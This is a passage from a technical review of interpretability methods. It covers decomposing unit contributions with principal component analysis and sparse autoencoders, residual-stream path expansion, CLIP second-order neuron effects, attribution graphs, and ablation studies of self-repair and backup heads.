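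Liu and colleagues instead returned to principal component analysis when they wanted to keep both positive and negative contributions. Their model of the mouse retina has 16 cell types in each of two hidden layers, so 256 paths run from a first-layer type through a second-layer type to a ganglion cell. They calculated each path's contribution at every moment of a film clip and analysed the resulting table. For one ganglion cell, four components accounted for 88% of the variance, and each included paths that raised the cell's firing and paths that lowered it. These components are easier to examine than those in ResNet-50 because the target is always the same cell and the network is much smaller. They still have to be at right angles to each other, though, so each one may combine several mechanisms or capture only part of one.

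### Gradients in sparse autoencoders for language models

Melander and colleagues measured how long contributions take to calculate in the language model Gemma-3n but didn't decompose them into modes. Most work on language models trains sparse autoencoders on activations, so Sanger's objection to analysing activations alone applies to that work too.

An autoencoder trained only to reproduce activations treats all reconstruction errors of the same size as equally bad, however they affect the output. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) nudged GPT-2's activations in random directions and found only a weak correlation between the size of the nudge and the change in the model's prediction error. The effects of equal-sized nudges differed by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction.

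They therefore used gradients to decide which features to keep. In a common design, the autoencoder keeps the *k* features with the highest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero. Olmo and colleagues' version ranks feature i by

zᵢ + βzᵢ|**d**ᵢ·**g**|

where zᵢ is its strength, **d**ᵢ is its direction in the layer, **g** is the gradient of the prediction error and β is a constant. The second term is β times the size of the feature's activation-times-gradient contribution to the error. The autoencoder still reconstructs activations, but it has to do so with features that are likely to affect the output.

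The researchers tested each feature by adding its direction to the model's activations. This raised the probability of the words associated with the feature more than five times as much, on average, as it did with ordinary features, and affected unrelated words less. Three human raters found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable. Much of the improvement came from having fewer features with no effect, rather than from increasing the effect of the strongest ones.

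Gradients can also help after training. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) ranks the features of an existing autoencoder using both activation and output gradient. On average, only 18.06% of the top features by activation alone were still in the top set when gradients were included.

Neither method finds groups of features whose contributions occur together, which is the purpose of a mode. *ADAG* (2026) comes closer by describing clusters of neurons in a language model. It gives each cluster one description of the input words that activate it and another of the output words it promotes or suppresses. In an example from the paper's labelling instructions, a cluster that responds mainly to "Dallas" and promotes Texas and its cities is labelled "Texas". Unlike the modes in CODEC, these descriptions include negative effects.

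Decomposing a language model's contributions may not require a sparse autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. A list of the neurons with the largest contributions would therefore be a sensible baseline for applying CODEC to language models.

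## Contributions along paths in residual networks and transformers

The methods described so far give each unit one contribution per input, regardless of how its effect reaches the output. In transformers, this contribution can be divided further by route, because every layer affects the output both directly and through later layers. The direct routes resemble the cross connections in Shultz and Elman's networks.

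A transformer keeps a vector for each token. Every attention head and MLP adds its own output to that vector, and later layers take the running sum as their input. This sum is the residual stream. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives the rule for layer *l* with H attention heads as

**r**ₗ = **r**ₗ₋₁ + **a**ₗ,₁ + … + **a**ₗ,H + **m**ₗ

where **a**ₗ,ₕ is the output of head h and **m**ₗ is the output of the MLP. The final vector is therefore the initial token vector plus the output of every head and MLP in the network. A fixed matrix converts it into logits, so multiplying each term by that matrix gives direct contributions that add up to the logits. An MLP's term splits further into one vector per neuron, the neuron's activation times its outgoing weights. The sum is exact even though heads and MLPs are nonlinear, because it uses the outputs they actually produced.

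Normalisation complicates this slightly, because most transformers divide the final vector by its standard deviation before the last matrix, and the standard deviation depends on all the contributions. Researchers usually treat the standard deviation measured on each input as a constant. The contributions then add up correctly for that input, but removing one would also rescale the others.

The output of an ordinary residual image classifier such as ResNet-50 doesn't split this way. Bu and Gandelsman (2025) point out in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* that these networks apply a ReLU after each addition, so the early layers' outputs no longer add up to the final output.

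*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives a small example of direct contributions. A one-layer model with two heads had to output the correct one of two names. The first head's output was close to the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second's was close to the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs roughly cancelled the incorrect name and strengthened the correct one. The first head raised both names' scores about equally, so it had little effect on the difference between them, though it may have raised both above other words.

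### Multiplying out the layers

A direct contribution includes only the last step of a computation. Suppose the residual stream is a single number x = 1, block A multiplies its input by 2, and block B multiplies its input by 3. After block A the stream is 1 + 2 = 3. Block B then adds 9, giving 12. The direct contributions are 1 from the input, 2 from A and 9 from B, but B's 9 depends partly on A. Multiplying out the two blocks separates the parts:

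(1 + B)(1 + A)x = x + Ax + Bx + BAx

| Path | Term | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | x | 1 |
| Through A only | Ax | 2 |
| Through B only | Bx | 3 |
| Through A, then B | BAx | 6 |

Removing A would lower the output by 8, its direct contribution of 2 plus the 6 that passes through B.

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made this kind of expansion a standard tool for studying transformers. Each extra block doubles the number of paths, so a network with 24 blocks has about 17 million. Counting attention heads separately makes the number grow faster. With 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can skip each layer or pass through any one of its heads, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths.

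The expansion also requires the blocks to be linear. Suppose B instead outputs max(0, input − 1), and both x and A's output are 1. B then outputs 1 for their sum but 0 for either alone, so the separate paths don't add up to the output. Attention is easier to handle than an MLP because a head's output is a weighted average of token vectors multiplied by a fixed matrix. If we hold the attention weights at their values for a given input, the head is linear.

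An exact split into paths can still be hard to interpret. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examined a one-layer transformer that correctly predicted "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". It split the logits into contributions from a direct path from the current token, a path through attention and a path through the MLP. The direct path gave its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicted "E" because all three paths scored it fairly highly. The largest direct weight from "IN" went to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. The paper attributes such weights to the model packing many connections into a small residual stream, so a large weight along a path is weak evidence that the path is useful.

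### Second-order effects in CLIP

With so many paths, an analyst must choose which to include. The most detailed study that combines such a choice with principal component analysis concerns CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns text into a vector in the same space. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest. A contribution to the image vector is also a vector in this space, so an analyst can compare it with text.

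In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) began by replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages over many images. ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 1 to 3 percentage points in three versions of the model. Nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. If MLP neurons matter, they must affect the output mainly through later layers.

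Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied those routes in a second paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. Besides the tokens for image patches, CLIP has a class token whose final vector becomes the output. Let pᵢ be a neuron's activation on token i, with i = 0 for the class token, and let **w** be the neuron's outgoing weight vector. Let P be the matrix that converts the final vector into the shared space. The neuron's first-order effect is its direct contribution, p₀P**w**. This is Sanger's product of activation and weight, with a vector of weights instead of a single weight.

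The second-order effect follows the neuron's output through one later attention head and then straight to the output. Head h has a fixed matrix Wʰ, and the class token gives token i an attention weight αᵢʰ. Adding over the tokens and over every head in every later layer gives

second-order effect = Σₕ Σᵢ (pᵢαᵢʰ)(PWʰ**w**)

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a direction that is the same for every image, apart from the effects of normalisation. To compute the effect, one runs the image through the network once, records the activations and attention weights, and multiplies them by directions calculated in advance.

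Sanger's hidden-unit slice for a neuron is a matrix of the neuron's effects, with a row for each image and a column for each output dimension. The slice of first-order effects can have only one component, like any hidden-unit slice without target signs. The slice of second-order effects can have more, because each later head has its own direction. Principal component analysis can therefore show whether the heads send a neuron's output in similar directions.

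From a set of about 5,000 images, Gandelsman and colleagues took those on which a neuron's effect was largest and found the first principal component **r** of these effects. They then approximated the neuron's effect on every image as x**r** + **b**, where x is a number that depends on the image and **b** is the neuron's average effect. In layer 9 of a 12-layer model, the first component explained 48.2% of the variance. Replacing all of a layer's second-order effects with these approximations caused what they called a "negligible" drop in accuracy. More than half of the variance therefore had little effect on accuracy, perhaps because it didn't help separate the classes or because it averaged out over many neurons.

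One direction per neuron isn't always enough. Bu and Gandelsman repeated the test on a version of CLIP built from a residual image classifier, where the neurons of the last block feed a single layer of attention heads. Keeping one component per neuron reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, and keeping four brought it back to 70.0%. Keeping one component for each pair of neuron and head lost no accuracy. The algebra guarantees this result, though they present it as a finding, because a neuron's effect through a single head is always a number times a fixed vector, as in the first-order slice.

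Gandelsman and colleagues also conclude that a neuron's second-order effect is significant on fewer than 2% of images. For each neuron, they kept the effect on the images where it was largest and replaced it with its average on the rest, which barely changed accuracy. Replacing the effect with its average on only the 100 images where it was largest reduced accuracy considerably.

They compared the second-order effect with the indirect effect, which is the total change in the output when they replaced a neuron's activation with its average. The first principal component of the indirect effect explained only 11.0% of the variance. Replacing the activations of all of layer 9's neurons with their averages left accuracy at 52.3%, compared with 29.6% when they removed those neurons' second-order effects. Accuracy fell less in the first case because later layers can compensate for a missing input,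 but not for a contribution subtracted from the final sum. The drop to 29.6% therefore reflects how much of the output arrives by the second-order paths, and it overstates how badly the network would do without the neurons.

### Describing the directions in words

Because **r** lies in the space that images and text share, the researchers could approximate it as a weighted sum of text vectors. A sparse coding algorithm chose the texts from either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions. One neuron's leading words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". Another's were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", which include several kinds of vehicle and at least one unrelated word. Accuracy approached its original level only with 128 texts per neuron, so the top four give a very incomplete description.

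To test the descriptions, the researchers used them to design images to fool CLIP. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found the 100 neurons whose directions best matched the difference between the two class names. They collected the words with the most weight in those neurons' descriptions, had a language model write captions that combined these words with the true class, and generated 100 images from the captions. They discarded images that lacked the true class or contained the other one. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that CLIP misclassified.

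| True class → CLIP's answer | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Words similar to the class difference | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Most of the images did not fool CLIP, and for birds and frogs the lead over similar words is within the variation between runs. But the ship and dog results are good evidence that the neurons' directions contain information about CLIP's mistakes that the class names alone don't.

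The second application was segmentation, marking the pixels that belong to an object. The researchers chose the 200 neurons whose directions best matched a class name, averaged their activations at each patch and applied a threshold. This method outperformed earlier ones that also needed no training for the task. The result supports the choice of neurons more than the second-order effects, because the segmentation map is made from ordinary activations.

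The method omits paths through two or more later heads and paths through later MLPs. It also omits a neuron's effect on later heads' attention weights, because it holds those weights fixed.

### Principal components of attention-head outputs

Attention heads make most of CLIP's direct contributions, and each head's output can vary in many directions. The 2023 CLIP paper summarised each head's outputs with TextSpan, an algorithm that resembles principal component analysis but allows only directions that correspond to a text. It picks the text direction along which the head's outputs vary most, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining texts, and repeats. Some heads had clear specialities, such as colours, shapes or counting. On a dataset where the background gives misleading clues about the type of bird, removing the heads associated with the background raised accuracy on the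 worst-affected group from 48% to 73%.

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) applied ordinary principal component analysis to the output of each head in several vision transformers, over 80,000 images. The first component held about 50% of the variance in early layers but only about 10% in late ones. The number of components needed for 99% of the variance kept rising with depth, while a nonlinear estimate of the number of dimensions peaked and then fell. The late heads' outputs therefore seem to lie on curved surfaces that linear components describe poorly. In CLIP, these late heads make the large direct contributions, so a single component captures little of the variance in the heads that would be most useful to summarise. Even so, for some late heads the first component alone led to nearly the same text descriptions as TextSpan.

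Basile and colleagues then adjusted the components to suit particular tasks. Their method, ResiDual, centres the output of each head and MLP, multiplies each component score by a weight learned from labelled images, and adds everything back together. A small component can therefore receive a large weight if it helps with the task. The table compares ways of adjusting OpenCLIP-L, a large open version of CLIP, on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and on average over ten datasets.

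| What the method adjusts | Learned numbers | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output, by any linear transformation | 590,000 | 75% | 91% |
| Components of the final output | 768 | 64% | 84% |
| Components of every head and MLP | 43,000 | 86% | 92% |
| Leading components of heads only | 13,200 | 85% | 91% |

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) attributes ResiDual's advantage over the linear transformation on house numbers to information in specialised heads that is lost when all the units' contributions are added together. On most other datasets, the linear transformation did about as well as ResiDual, so this kind of loss may be unusual.

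Recent work on language models uses principal components of head outputs more as a check than as a main method. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a signal at one of several positions in the input of three language models. The researchers identified important heads by replacing one head's output at a time, then plotted three principal components for every head in the same layer. The outputs of the selected heads formed a separate cluster for each position, while those of the other heads formed a single cloud. The plots agree with the replacement experiments, though they include only runs that the model answered correctly. The clusters alone would show that a head's output contains the position, but not that the model uses it.

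*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead derives principal directions from the heads' weights, to find the parts of the residual stream that many heads share. The method needs no input data, but it can't show which inputs use a direction, a weakness it shares with Hinton's weight diagrams.

### Attribution graphs

Another way to handle MLPs is to replace them with something easier to trace. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. In their version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

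For a given prompt, they fix the attention weights and normalisation at their actual values and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The remaining connections between features are linear. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ adds up all the linear paths from s to t, through attention heads and the residual stream. This is again Sanger's product, now calculated between any two features. The contributions into a feature sum to its total input, so completeness holds at every step. A graph of these contributions traces the prompt's tokens through successive features to the logits.

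In one example, the prompt introduced a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and began its acronym with "N", and the model continued with "DAG". The graph had separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promoted the matching letters, and from there to the output.

Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. They replace the contributions with their absolute values and rescale those entering each feature to sum to 1. If A is now the matrix of these values, the influence along paths of every length is

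A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. One matrix inversion therefore replaces a huge list of paths. But absolute values hide cancellation, so a feature can have a large influence even if its effects along different paths add up to zero. With the usual settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Without error terms, the best replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts. The researchers therefore checked the graphs by removing features from the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses. Predictions of the effects were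 much less accurate many layers after the change.

Holding the attention weights fixed can remove the most interesting step. When a prompt mentioned "Aunt Sally" and later ended with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it with "Sally". The graph showed that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by splitting the attention score, before it becomes a weight, into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. One important pair consisted of features for the names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing the one at "Sally" in the relevant heads made the model predict generic aunts' names instead.

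They also wanted to know which heads were responsible for each connection, but the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. They therefore placed features at every layer, so that no connection passes through a chain of heads in different layers. Several heads in the same layer can still carry one connection, but their contributions add up, so the researchers could calculate each head's share. But this meant giving up the transcoder's linear treatment of MLPs, and a contribution through an MLP may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

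Other researchers have since built attribution graphs for vision-language models, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), and for image generators, in *DifFRACT* (2026). Each DifFRACT graph covers one feature at one position and one step of the generation process.

Attribution graphs include far more paths than the second-order effects in CLIP, but they don't provide the comparison across inputs that principal component analysis does. A contribution matrix has the same columns for every input, whereas two prompts can activate largely different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They group related features by hand, which makes a graph easier to read but doesn't show whether the same mechanism operates on another prompt.

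## Testing whether a component is something the network uses

The papers by Shultz and Elman and by Shultz and colleagues both end with the prediction that ablating a hidden unit that loads on a component should impair whatever the component does. For example, removing a unit that loads on the component for addition and multiplication should make the network confuse the two operations. Neither paper reports testing this. The group's later paper, *Analysis of Knowledge Representations in Cascade Correlation Networks* (Takane, Oshima-Takane and Shultz, 1999), applied several analysis tools to the same kind of network, but its abstract doesn't mention ablation. The closest published test seems to be CODEC's removal of the channels in a mode, which mainly reduced performance on the matching class, but those modes weren't principal components.

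### What the loadings predict

The prediction needs a correction, which follows from the earlier formula for z. Take a network with one output and unstandardised contributions, and ablate a unit by fixing it at its average activation. On each pattern, the unit's contribution differs from its mean by the sum, over all components, of its loading times the pattern's score. Ablation removes that amount from z. If a component's loadings add up to R and the unit's loading is v, the component's effect on z changes from R × score to

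(R − v) × score

In the earlier example with loadings of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.5, R is 0.7. Ablating the first unit reduces R to 0.1, which nearly eliminates the component's effect, as the McGill papers predict. Ablating the third unit raises R to 1.2, which strengthens the effect. When two units cancel and R is 0, ablating either one gives the component an effect it didn't have before. A large loading therefore predicts a large change, but the change is an impairment only if the loading has the same sign as R and is no more than twice the size of R.

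(This formula covers only the unit's direct effect and leaves out any effect through later hidden units.)

A unit usually loads on several components, so ablating it disturbs all of them. A cleaner test removes one component from all the units at once. Subtracting the component from the contributions and dividing by the output weights gives the new activations:

new aⱼ = aⱼ − score × Cov(aⱼ, score) / λ

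Here λ is the component's eigenvalue. The formula follows from S**v** = λ**v**, which makes unit j's loading equal to wⱼCov(aⱼ, score)/λ, so the weight cancels. The formula removes from each activation the part that a straight-line fit could predict from the component score. The analyst then runs the rest of the network with the new activations.

If the units connect only to the output, removing the component must lower z by R × score, so we learn nothing new about z by running the network. We can still check whether the errors occur on the patterns we would expect from the component's label. If other layers follow the units, we can also learn from how those layers respond. Any large enough disturbance will cause errors, so we need a baseline, which we can get by removing a random direction with the same variance.

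### Contribution and relevance

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's training-set error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted to trim the least relevant units, leaving a smaller network that might be easier to describe.

A unit with large outgoing weights might not matter, for example because the units it feeds are already near the flat part of their activation curves or have small outgoing weights themselves. In one test, a network had four inputs. The first was enough to determine the correct answer, while the second had a correlation of only 0.6 with it. After training, these inputs had average weights of 3.15 and 1.23, but the first had a relevance of 5.36 and the second had almost none.

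Contribution depends on activation as well as weight, but it can still differ greatly from relevance. Suppose a unit contributes 2 to z and the correct output is 1. If z is 8, removing the unit lowers the output from 0.9997 to 0.9975, so the error barely changes. If z is 1, removing it lowers the output from 0.73 to 0.27, and the network gives the wrong answer. Relevance also averages over patterns, so it doesn't show which ones depend on the unit.

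Measuring relevance exactly requires a pass through the training set for every unit. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying each unit's activation by a coefficient α, normally 1, and approximated relevance by the rate at which the error falls as α increases. By the chain rule, this rate is minus the activation times the gradient of the error, which is the activation-times-gradient contribution with the negative of the error in place of the output.

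The choice of error measure can change which unit appears more relevant. Mozer and Smolensky trained 100 networks on a task with a rule and one exception. One hidden unit handled the rule and the other handled the exception. Without the exception unit, the network was still right on 15 of the 16 inputs. With the absolute error, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which is the wrong order, because the gradient of the squared error shrinks as an output approaches its target and the exception was always the last pattern the network learned.

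In experiments, removing a hidden unit often left performance above the training criterion, even without retraining. A unit can therefore have low relevance either because it does nothing or because other units can compensate for its removal. If two units duplicate each other, each may have a relevance near zero even though removing both would severely reduce performance.

### When one contribution can flip the output

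The ratio that Bullinaria and Nick Chater used shows when removing a single contribution is enough to change the answer. Let C be a contribution divided by z, the total including the bias. Removing the contribution leaves

z − Cz = (1 − C)z

If C is above 1, removing the unit changes the sign of the total and moves the output to the other side of 0.5. In the first table of contributions, z was −0.9 and hidden unit 2 contributed −4.0, so its C was 4.4. Removing that unit changes z to 3.1 and moves the output across 0.5. Hidden unit 1 contributed 3.6, almost as much in size, but its C was −4.0. Removing it lowers z further, to −4.5.

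As described earlier, every pattern in the smallest networks had at least one contribution with C greater than 1, but no pattern did in networks with more than about 150 hidden units. In those larger networks, removing a single contribution would never flip the output, even if the units involved were essential as a group.

Bullinaria and Chater also counted contributions with ratios above 0.5 and 0.3, because removing N contributions can flip the output if each has a ratio above 1/N. For example, removing two contributions with ratios of 0.6 changes z to −0.2z. Bullinaria concluded that a reasonably robust network needs tens, if not hundreds, of times the minimum number of hidden units. The McGill test of single units therefore suits small networks. In a large network, removing one unit would probably do little damage even if the component mattered, which is another reason to ablate the whole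 component.

### Later layers can compensate

In a deep network, a unit's direct contribution can differ from the effect of ablating it, even when no other unit duplicates that unit. The direct effect is the change in the output when the unit changes and everything else stays fixed. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers. Ablation may do more damage than the direct effect suggests, because it also removes information that later layers use.

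In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts about facts and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the score of the model's preferred answer fell by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss.

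Some of this compensation came from later attention layers that increased their own contributions. The rest came from late MLPs, which had been lowering the score of the preferred answer and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering "erasure". Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later MLP to subtract 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This drop is a fair measure of the head's net effect, which the direct contribution of 1 overstates. But if another head takes over only after the ablation, the small drop hides how much the first head normally contributes to the logit.

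Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, using 1 million tokens for some of their models. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct word's logit rose when they ablated a head that had been supporting it.

Some self-repair occurred even when no later layer could compensate for the removed head, because of the final normalisation. Removing a head whose contribution points in a similar direction to the rest makes the sum of the contributions shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. For example, suppose one head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it amplifies the other contributions by 2%. They grow from 14.5 to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of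 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They advise either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding replacement with zeros, because replacement with zeros changes the length most.

Attention weights have a similar property because they must sum to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes two positions that hold the same information and both receive large weights. Suppressing either one shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays the same until both are suppressed.

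### Backups and counterweights

If a backup unit is completely inactive in the intact network, its contributions are zero on every input, so it can't load on any component. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact network.

GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads normally copy the name, and earlier work had identified eight backup heads. The correct name originally led the wrong one by 2.57, and removing the three main heads changed that lead by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

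Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after they removed the three main heads. Ranking heads by this increase placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was correct only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The increase was thus specific to removing the heads that the backups replace.

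Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is already present before ablation. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect. They varied these neurons' signal in steps and measured how much later neurons and directions supported the right answer. For 68 of 81 later directions, support followed a reliable straight line as the signal changed, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would have produced a bend. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which gave more support, or less opposition, as the main signal weakened. The lines also predicted intermediate steps fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91).

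The two accounts partly conflict over GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the name task followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. The intact-network methods in the other study also did better than chance, which suggests that the backups weren't completely dormant. Some heads may act as both backups and counterweights. Most of the evidence for counterweights comes from one true-or-false task, so it is too early to treat them as the general explanation.

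A contribution matrix can show signs of counterweights. If one unit's contribution rises whenever another's falls, a component will tend to give them opposite loadings, as in the cancelling example. But the two units might instead be responding independently to the same earlier signal. The covariance matrix can't distinguish these cases, but ablating the first unit and seeing whether the second one's contribution changes can.

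Ahmad and colleagues also show that the choice of replacement value can change what an ablation tests. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Setting it to the mean, 4, removes the difference, but setting it to 0, well below the false value, gives later layers a stronger "false" signal than either statement produces. The mean is the natural replacement for principal component scores, because after centring they are already measured from the mean.

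A component removed at one layer may reappear in later layers. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) erased a direction at depth 8 of a network and found that 98.7% to 99.8% of it had returned by the final layer. Erasing it at depths 3 to 8 had almost no effect on the output, while erasing it at depth 25 had a measurable effect. After removing a component, the analyst should therefore check whether it reappears, because a null result from an early layer may only mean that later layers rebuilt the component.

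### Patterns that principal component analysis creates

Ablation can show that a direction matters even if its label is wrong. Principal components depend only on the columns' means, variances and covariances, which very different datasets can share. *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) illustrates this with three sets of points that have the same components: a plain cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a drawing of a dinosaur.

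Their commentary concerns Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which showed that smooth data can produce wave-shaped components even when nothing oscillates. Konstantin (2012) took 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one list of numbers and found that the leading components were close to sine and cosine waves. If every shift is equally likely and values that leave one end return at the other, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them. The eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are sines and cosines, whatever the original list.

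Contributions measured over time, as in the models of the retina, usually change gradually from one film frame to the next. Their component scores can therefore look like waves even if nothing in the network oscillates.

To control for chance structure, analysts usually shuffle each column separately, which preserves its variance but breaks its relation to the others, and repeat the analysis many times. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning* (2026), a study of model neurons, used a permutation test with 10,000 iterations to judge the share of variance on each component. Such a test is especially useful for contributions because unequal weights alone can produce a dominant component. In the earlier pair with output weights of 4 and 0.05, the first component held 99.99% of the variance. It would still hold 99.98% if the two units were unrelated, so the high share is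 no evidence that they work together.

Ordinary shuffling doesn't control for phantom oscillations, because it also destroys the smoothness that causes them. Shifting each column by a different random amount of time is better, because it keeps each contribution smooth while breaking the alignment between units. Another useful control is to run the same inputs through an untrained network, which the NETtalk studies didn't report doing.

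### Different inputs, different components

The mix of inputs can change the order of the components even when the network stays the same. Suppose one group of patterns makes up a fraction p of the table, and its mean lies a distance d from the mean of the rest. The separation between the groups accounts for a variance of p(1 − p)d². In Bullinaria's reading network, 2% of the patterns had the short "i" sound, which gives about 0.02d². Choosing equal numbers of patterns with and without the sound would raise this to 0.25d², about twelve times as much.

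As a partial check, the analyst can keep the loadings from one set of inputs, use them to score a held-out set, and see whether the component still separates the same things. If both sets come from the same source, they share its imbalances, so it helps to repeat the test with a different mix of inputs.

Testing on held-out inputs also helps prevent choosing a label after seeing the plot. This testing revealed the faulty directions from Bullinaria's discriminant analysis, which could separate even random groups of words. When the network had 30 hidden units instead of 300, the adjusted direction could still separate the real groups but not the random ones. Bullinaria suggests using random groups to judge how far to trust a direction.

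The same idea would help test the two-spirals result. The researchers reported a separation on components 2 and 4, but six components form 15 possible pairs. One could assign the points to two groups at random, giving mirror-image points opposite labels as in the real task, and find the line that best separates the groups for each pair of components. If random labels often gave error rates near 11.3%, the reported separation would mean little.

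### Rotation and repeated training

A good fit doesn't determine which axes to use. In the continuous XOR network, two components followed x and y. Rotating these axes by 45 degrees would give one component for x + y and another for x − y. Together, the new components would capture exactly the same variance, so the retained components would reconstruct the contributions equally well, but someone interpreting them would describe the network differently.

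Ablating the whole plane can't distinguish between these descriptions, because both pairs of axes span it. Removing one axis at a time can help. If removing the x axis mainly disrupts distinctions based on x, and likewise for y, the original labels describe separable effects. If removing any direction in the plane causes mixed errors, the analyst should describe the plane as a whole.

Training several networks shows which findings depend on the starting weights. In Shultz and Elman's three XOR networks, the loadings and the descriptions of the components differed, although all three networks made the same distinctions between inputs. Hidden units have no natural match across networks, but component scores can be compared directly because they have one row per input. Comparing the whole space spanned by the retained scores is better than pairing components by number, since a small change in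 variance can reverse their order and rotation can mix them. Agreement is convincing only if it exceeds the agreement between untrained networks given the same inputs.
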